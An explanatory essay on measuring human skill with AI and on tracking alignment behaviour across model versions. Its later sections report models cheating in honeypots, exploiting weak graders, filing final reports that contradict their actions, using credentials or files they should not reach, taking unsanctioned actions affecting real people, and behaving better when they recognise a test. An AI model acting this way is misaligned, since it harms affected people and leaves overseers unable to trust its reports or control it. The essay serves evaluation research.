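In an invented example, Ana and Ben attempt problems of difficulty 0. Alone, Ana solves 60% and Ben 40%, so their solo abilities are 0.41 and −0.41 logits. With the same AI, Ana solves 80% and Ben 75%, or 1.39 and 1.10 logits. The scale again needs a zero, so we set their average joint ability to 0. The AI then contributes 1.24 logits, and Ana and Ben have joint abilities of 0.14 and −0.14. Ana's lead shrinks from 0.81 logits alone to 0.29 with AI.

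Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People who did well alone also did best with AI, but those who did worse alone gained more. Working well with AI was still a distinct ability from working well alone, since people who were good at inferring what others know and think did better with AI but no better alone.

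*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that a model with separate solo and joint abilities was estimated to predict new answers better than one with a single ability, by about five standard errors. People who gained more on problems the AI could solve by itself also tended to gain more on those it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80). That would be surprising if they were only passing on the AI's answers.

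People can do better with AI than alone without adding anything to what the AI would do by itself, so a tester who wants to credit the person has to test the AI alone too. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review of 106 experiments, found that on average people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, if a person scores 60%, the AI 85% and the pair 80%, the pair does 20 points better than the person alone but 5 points worse than the AI alone.

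Short experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that most studies give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In its reanalysis of earlier experiments, human–AI combinations did somewhat better when people found out whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not.

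### Whether experienced users do better

If people learn to use AI, experienced users should succeed more often on comparable tasks. Anthropic tested this on a sample of conversations from one week in February 2026, comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

| Comparison | Experienced users' lead in success rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
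| Within the same narrow kind of task | About 3 points |
| Same kind of task, also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

So up to two fifths of the original lead came from experienced users' choice of tasks. These users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction, which might partly explain their success.

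The remaining 3 or 4 points may not come from learning. Anthropic points out that people who signed up early may always have been different, and that those who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people join and nobody improves. Half of them succeed 70% of the time and the other half 60%. If 40 of the weaker half leave within six months, the average among those who remain rises from 65% to 68.3%, an increase about as large as the lead Anthropic found.

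Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and it might have been more lenient when users phrased their requests clearly or said they were satisfied. Even a narrow category such as corporate financial analysis contains both easy and hard requests.

Following the same people would be more convincing. A tester could compare each user's first month with their seventh on the same kinds of task, including only people who stayed for both. The AI will probably have changed in between, so the tester should also compare beginners at the start of the period with beginners at the end, and subtract that improvement. If continuing users improved by 7 points and the later beginners did 4 points better than the earlier ones, experience would account for about 3 points. This assumes that the two groups of beginners were alike and that a better AI helps beginners and experienced users equally.

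### What the person can do without the AI

A person who gets better results with AI may have learned something about the work, or may only have learned to use the AI. A score with AI can't show which, because working alone and working with AI are distinct abilities. To find out, evaluators have to test the person afterwards on comparable tasks without the AI.

Hua's developers don't provide this test because they still had Opus 4.8. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 comes closer. Hua reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared GitHub developers in Italy with developers elsewhere in Europe and found no change in experienced developers' overall output after the ban. As with Fable 5, a government set the date, so the developers did not choose when to stop. The result suggests that experienced developers could still do their work without ChatGPT at that point. But ChatGPT was about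 four months old, which left little time for skills to fade, and output on self-chosen projects is a rough measure of skill. Developers could also have switched to easier tasks.

A trial designed for this question would randomise both practice and testing. Suppose 200 junior analysts all score 50% on a test without AI. For the next three months, only a randomly chosen group may use AI at work. At the end, everyone takes two equated versions of the test, one with AI and one without, in random order. The scores below are invented.

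| Practice | Test with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 80% | 52% |
| Without AI | 74% | 60% |

Compared with practising alone, practising with AI raised people's scores by 6 points when they used AI and lowered them by 8 points when they didn't. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, each difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The analysts who practised with AI didn't lose skill, since their unaided scores went from 50% to 52%, but they missed most of what the others learned by doing the work themselves. Without the group that practised alone, the trial would have shown only a 2-point gain, and practising with AI would have looked harmless.

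An employer whose staff will always have the AI should care more about the 80% and the 74%. The last column matters more if the analysts will have to check the AI's work, because they will need to notice mistakes the AI missed.

### What each design can credit to the person

Most of these designs measure the AI, or the person and the AI together.

| Design | What it measures | Credit to the person | Main weakness |
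|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates adjusted for task mix | Person and AI together | None separately | Tasks within a category get harder or easier |
| AI allowed at random for each task | Effect of AI on the submitted tasks | None | People hold back tasks |
| Model withdrawn by an outside event | Effect of access to that model | None | The available outcome may be insensitive |
| Fixed task with models assigned at random | Difference between the models | None | One task may not be typical |
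| Item response model of solo and joint ability | Skill alone and with AI | Skill relative to others with the same AI | The order may change with another AI |
| Experienced and new users compared | Link between experience and success | Some, if the groups were alike at the start | Unsuccessful users leave |
| Practice assigned at random, then a test without AI | What people learned from the work | Skill they keep without AI | Slow and expensive |

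A tester can find out whether people have become better at using AI by testing new participants with the old model. METR could repeat its pilot in a year with newly recruited participants, giving some of them Opus 4.6 again and the others a new model. If the Opus 4.6 group matched the original participants' eight-hour result in six hours, people would have become 1.33 times as fast with the same model. If the group with the new model needed three hours, they would be 2.67 times as fast as the original participants, and dividing by 1.33 would give the new model's share of the speed-up, a factor of 2. This works only if METR recruits the same kind of people, keeps the same tools around the old model and keeps the task secret, since participants who had read about good solutions would look more skilled than they were.

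## Track alignment behaviour across model versions

Developers also want to know whether a new version of a model deceives users, flatters them, refuses requests or oversteps its instructions more often than the last version. A change in the test can distort comparisons of these tendencies just as it can distort comparisons of ability. An early comparison of ChatGPT's versions went wrong because of its test items.

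*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June version got 2.4%.

All 500 numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and only the default guess had changed.

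Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers to the test in a revision that August. On the revised test, the March version of GPT-4 scored 84% and the June version scored 51%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the June score fits the guessing explanation but the March score doesn't. The two teams may have chosen composites of different difficulty. For example, 4,370 is obviously not prime, but 4,369 (17 × 257) takes some work to rule out. In October 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no evidence of lost capability, only of changed behaviour on certain prompts. I think GPT-4 probably got worse at this task as the researchers had worded it, but by much less than the first version of the paper suggested.

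The paper's coding test had a related problem. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in extra formatting, although the prompt asked for code only, and this made the programs fail. Once Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the formatting, GPT-4's success rate was 70% in June, up from 50% in March. The model had become better at coding but worse at following that instruction, and the original score combined the two changes.

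Some changes between versions are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions again, and that its answers changed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. On 500 questions, 7% is 35 changed answers. If each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score typically moves by about 6 answers, or 1.2 percentage points. The paper also says that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states the smallest change the study could detect. A tester can find this out by first running the old version twice and comparing the results.

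### Test for both kinds of mistake

A refusal test can fail in the same way as the prime-number test. If every request in it is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so developers also test harmless requests. The table shows results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, published at release.

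| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, API | Refusals of harmless requests, API | Safe answers to harmful requests, Claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, Opus 5 refused fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 5 but also gave fewer safe answers to harmful ones, as it would if it were just more inclined to answer. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on both measures, which a change in how readily it answers can't explain. But through the API, where the models had no standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave fewer safe answers than Opus 5. Its better result on Claude.ai therefore probably came from the instructions that Anthropic adds there. Whether Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5 depends on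 whether those instructions are counted as part of the system being tested.

### A scale for tendencies

To put a tendency on a scale, we can adapt the Rasch formula:

p(bad behaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(tendency + difficulty)))

In an alignment test, an item's difficulty is how strongly the scenario invites the bad behaviour. A user who asks for comments on a poem invites some flattery, but one who adds that the poem took ten years and that criticism would be crushing invites much more.

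Suppose version 1 deceived users in 10% of last year's scenarios and version 2 does so in 5% of this year's. The rate may have fallen because the new scenarios are less likely to prompt deception. The tester can check this by running version 1 on the new scenarios.

| Version 1 on the new set | New scenarios, compared with the old | Version 2's tendency, compared with version 1's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More inviting by 0.81 logits | Lower by 1.56 logits |
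| 10% | Equally inviting | Lower by 0.75 logits |
| 5% | Milder by 0.75 logits | The same |
| 3% | Milder by 1.28 logits | Higher by 0.53 logits |

At low rates, halving the rate lowers the tendency by about 0.7 logits. A fall from 1% to 0.5% is therefore about as large on this scale as a fall from 10% to 5%, but it is much harder to detect.

The rerun works only if version 1 hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A company can switch a model name to an updated model, so the tester needs a dated version or a stored copy.

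### How developers compare versions when the test changes

Anthropic has an automated attacker that tries to get models past their cybersecurity safeguards. For the Fable 5.1 card, it removed two of the attacker's tasks, added seven, switched to a newer grading model and fixed the number of runs at eight per model. Any of these changes could have changed the results, so Anthropic also re-ran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

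Anthropic also replaced its test of whether models help with covert influence campaigns. The new test has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. It includes requests that look like ordinary work, such as editing text, and counts partial help as harmful, both of which would tend to make a model look worse. The card warns that older models' results may differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates", so comparisons between models should use figures from the same card.

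Results from a fixed set of scenarios can differ greatly from results on the latest ones. Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model used, or looked for, credentials it should not have had. It found none for Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of training environments that dated back to the earliest models in the comparison. Across the model's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%. The newer environments may prompt the behaviour more often, or training may have taught the model to avoid it only in the familiar ones. Running an older model in the newer environments would help show which explanation is right.

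The fixed set does show an improvement on another measure. In environments that the models shared, a classifier flagged 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's for a final report that contradicted what the model had done, a drop of 1.2 logits. These are also training episodes, so the figures describe models that were still changing.

The rate of misbehaviour can also fall because a model no longer has the opportunity to misbehave. While an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same, and fixed the flaw. Opus 5 took the test only after the fix, so we can't tell from its clean record whether it would have exploited the flaw too.

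Weaker models may miss opportunities to cheat that stronger models find. Anthropic had checked its computer-use training tasks with older models, which failed to find some of the ways to cheat. It later judged that about half of these tasks either rewarded cheating or left room for it. An older model that never cheats on such a task may be honest, or it may not have noticed that it could cheat. Testers can ask each model directly to look for the flaw that allows cheating, then compare cheating rates only on the tasks where both models can find it.

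The mix of topics also affects the measured change, as it does for Epoch's index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports better behaviour than Opus 5's in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse behaviour in those about surveillance and influence campaigns. Records of test changes can also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Mythos 5, which had described a change to the grading of a capability test, because the published runs did not yet include that change.

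### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than in real use. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, the same scenarios become easier for the new version to pass. This is differential item functioning. It can affect nearly every scenario at once, and then comparing scenarios with one another won't reveal it.

Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to recognise tests unusually often. Researchers at Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it had treated a scenario as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports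 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The 43% and 96% figures are compatible because the tests were different and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it.

Neither figure shows how much the model's behaviour changed, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a small attempt to measure the effect on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

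| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −0.16 logits |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −1.92 logits |
| Fable 5.2's improvement | 0.95 logits | 2.71 logits | |

The newer version cheated less either way, but its improvement looks almost three times as large when the prompt reveals the test. This result comes from one scenario, and peralice calls the work tentative. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited a weak grader on an ordinary coding task. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly in scenarios that are easy to recognise as traps.

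Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by AISI, with real internet access, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

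Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. A lower rate of bad behaviour is consistent with both explanations. Suppose version 1 cheats in 10% of scenarios and never recognises a test. Version 2 recognises 80% of the scenarios as tests and never cheats in those, but still cheats in 10% of the rest. Its overall rate is 2%, the same as if training had cut cheating to 2% everywhere. In real use, the test-aware model would cheat about five times as often as the better-trained one. A lower rate therefore shows that the new version behaved better in those tests, but not that it will do so when it believes the stakes are real.

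### Attempts to correct for recognition

The simplest correction counts only the scenarios in which the new version shows no sign of suspecting a test. But these scenarios may prompt less misbehaviour in either version. Suppose version 1 cheats in 12% of the scenarios that version 2 recognises as tests and 2% of those it doesn't, or 10% overall. If version 2 also cheats in 2% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise, it has not improved on them, but comparing its 2% with version 1's overall 10% would suggest that it had. Evaluators should instead compare both versions on the scenarios that version 2 doesn't recognise.

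This correction also depends on detecting when a model suspects it is being tested. A model can suspect this without writing it down, and AISI's tests suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

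Another approach is to vary at random whether the model believes it is being tested, as peralice did by adding a line to the prompt. This avoids comparing different scenarios. But the line may also hint that the tester disapproves of cheating, and a model may suspect a test even without it. The tester could add a third condition, with a line that discourages cheating but doesn't mention a test. If this line lowers cheating as much as the original one, cheating may not have fallen because the model recognised the test.

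Developers can also weaken the internal activity that accompanies recognition and observe whether the model behaves worse. Because any interference may disrupt the model, they need to compare the effect with that of an equally strong random change. Even then, they can't be sure they have removed all recognition.

Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but conditions still change between versions. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 may misrepresent what users want slightly more often than Mythos 5 when delegating work to other agents, but says changes to its own safeguards and instructions could explain the difference.

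### The same prompts in ten languages

A language can change how strongly a prompt invites bad behaviour, just as a new scenario can. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* separates the possible reasons with an item response model. Zhang, Patel and colleagues gave 315 prompts, most of them harmful, to 16 models in ten languages. They ran most models at four settings of randomness, making 61 configurations, and collected ten answers per prompt in each language, or about 1.9 million in all. An AI grader marked each answer as safe or unsafe. In words, their formula is

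log-odds of a safe answer = discrimination × (robustness + model's language adjustment − prompt difficulty − language difficulty − prompt's extra difficulty in that language)

Robustness is the tendency with its sign reversed. The last term is the differential item functioning, and all the language terms are zero in English. If discrimination is 1, a model with robustness 1.5 answers a prompt of difficulty −1.5 safely 95% of the time in English. The rate falls to 85% in Swahili if the model's adjustment is −0.2, the language adds 0.3 to the difficulty, and the differential item functioning for this prompt adds another 0.8. A table of average rates would not show how much each term contributed to the fall.

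Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 from the Grok family, although earlier research had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of the gap. If one round of testing used only English prompts and the next used half English and half Bengali, Grok's unsafe rate would fall from 22% to about 17% without any change in the model.

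Mistranslation gave some prompts extra difficulty in one language. In one, a phrase about hot-wiring a car had become "warm a car". Such errors caused several extreme cases, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the extra difficulty. The test also had the prime-number problem. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, but a model that refused them still got credit for safety.

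The estimates of extra difficulty depend on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with another reference language, about 55 of the 100 prompts with the most extra difficulty typically stayed in the top 100. That is far more than chance would produce, but too few to be confident that any one prompt belongs there.

The most relevant result for tracking new versions is a prediction test by Zhang and colleagues, which measured how often a method ranks a random safe answer above a random unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. When a language was left out of the fit, the item response model scored 0.875, while averages by language did no better than guessing. When a model family was left out, the item response model scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from a simple table of average rates for each prompt and language. The item response model was therefore mainly useful for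 new languages. For a new family, running the old and new models on the same prompts is safer than relying on the item response model.

Configurations that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, which supports using a single scale for refusals. This doesn't show that deception or flattery belongs on the same scale. peralice's impression that Fable 5.2 cheats less than Opus 5.5 in honeypots but lies about as much suggests that even cheating and lying need separate scales.

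### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

Mythos 5's 9 of 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. If a later version acted this way in 4 of 43 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Rarer behaviour needs far more runs. For two low rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials per version is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, it gives

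n = 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

The tester would then expect about 47 bad runs from one version and 24 from the other. For higher rates, a slightly more exact formula gives the first row of the table.

| Old rate | New rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 |

With only 1,000 trials each, the safer version would have fewer bad runs 47% of the time, the same number 35% of the time and more 18% of the time. Even if a version had no bad runs in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. It would take about 6,000 clean runs to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 2,000.

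Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't provide 47,000 independent trials. Suppose the tester runs 100 scenarios 470 times each, and runs of the same scenario correlate at 0.01 in ways that differ between the versions. These runs give only as much information about scenarios in general as 8,300 independent ones. More repeats could never raise that above 10,000, so the tester would have to write more scenarios to exceed it.

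Grading errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good runs, the measured rates become about 2 and 1.5 in 1,000, and the tester needs 110,000 trials per version instead of 47,000. Having people review every flagged run would remove these false alarms, and with rates this low they would have fewer than 200 runs to check.

Testers can run fewer trials if they make the scenarios more tempting. Raising the difficulty by 4.7 logits would turn rates of 0.1% and 0.05% into about 10% and 5%, which testers can tell apart with 430 trials per version. This assumes that the versions differ by the same number of logits in mild and extreme scenarios. If training has mainly taught the new version to resist blatant temptations, the test will exaggerate its improvement in ordinary use. Comparing the versions at two or three levels of temptation, all with measurable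 rates, gives some evidence about whether the gap stays constant.

Even this won't be enough for some behaviours, which Anthropic says are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well. It calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. Real use provides many more trials. If the old version is safe enough to keep running, the developer can split requests between the two versions at random so that both get the same kind of work.
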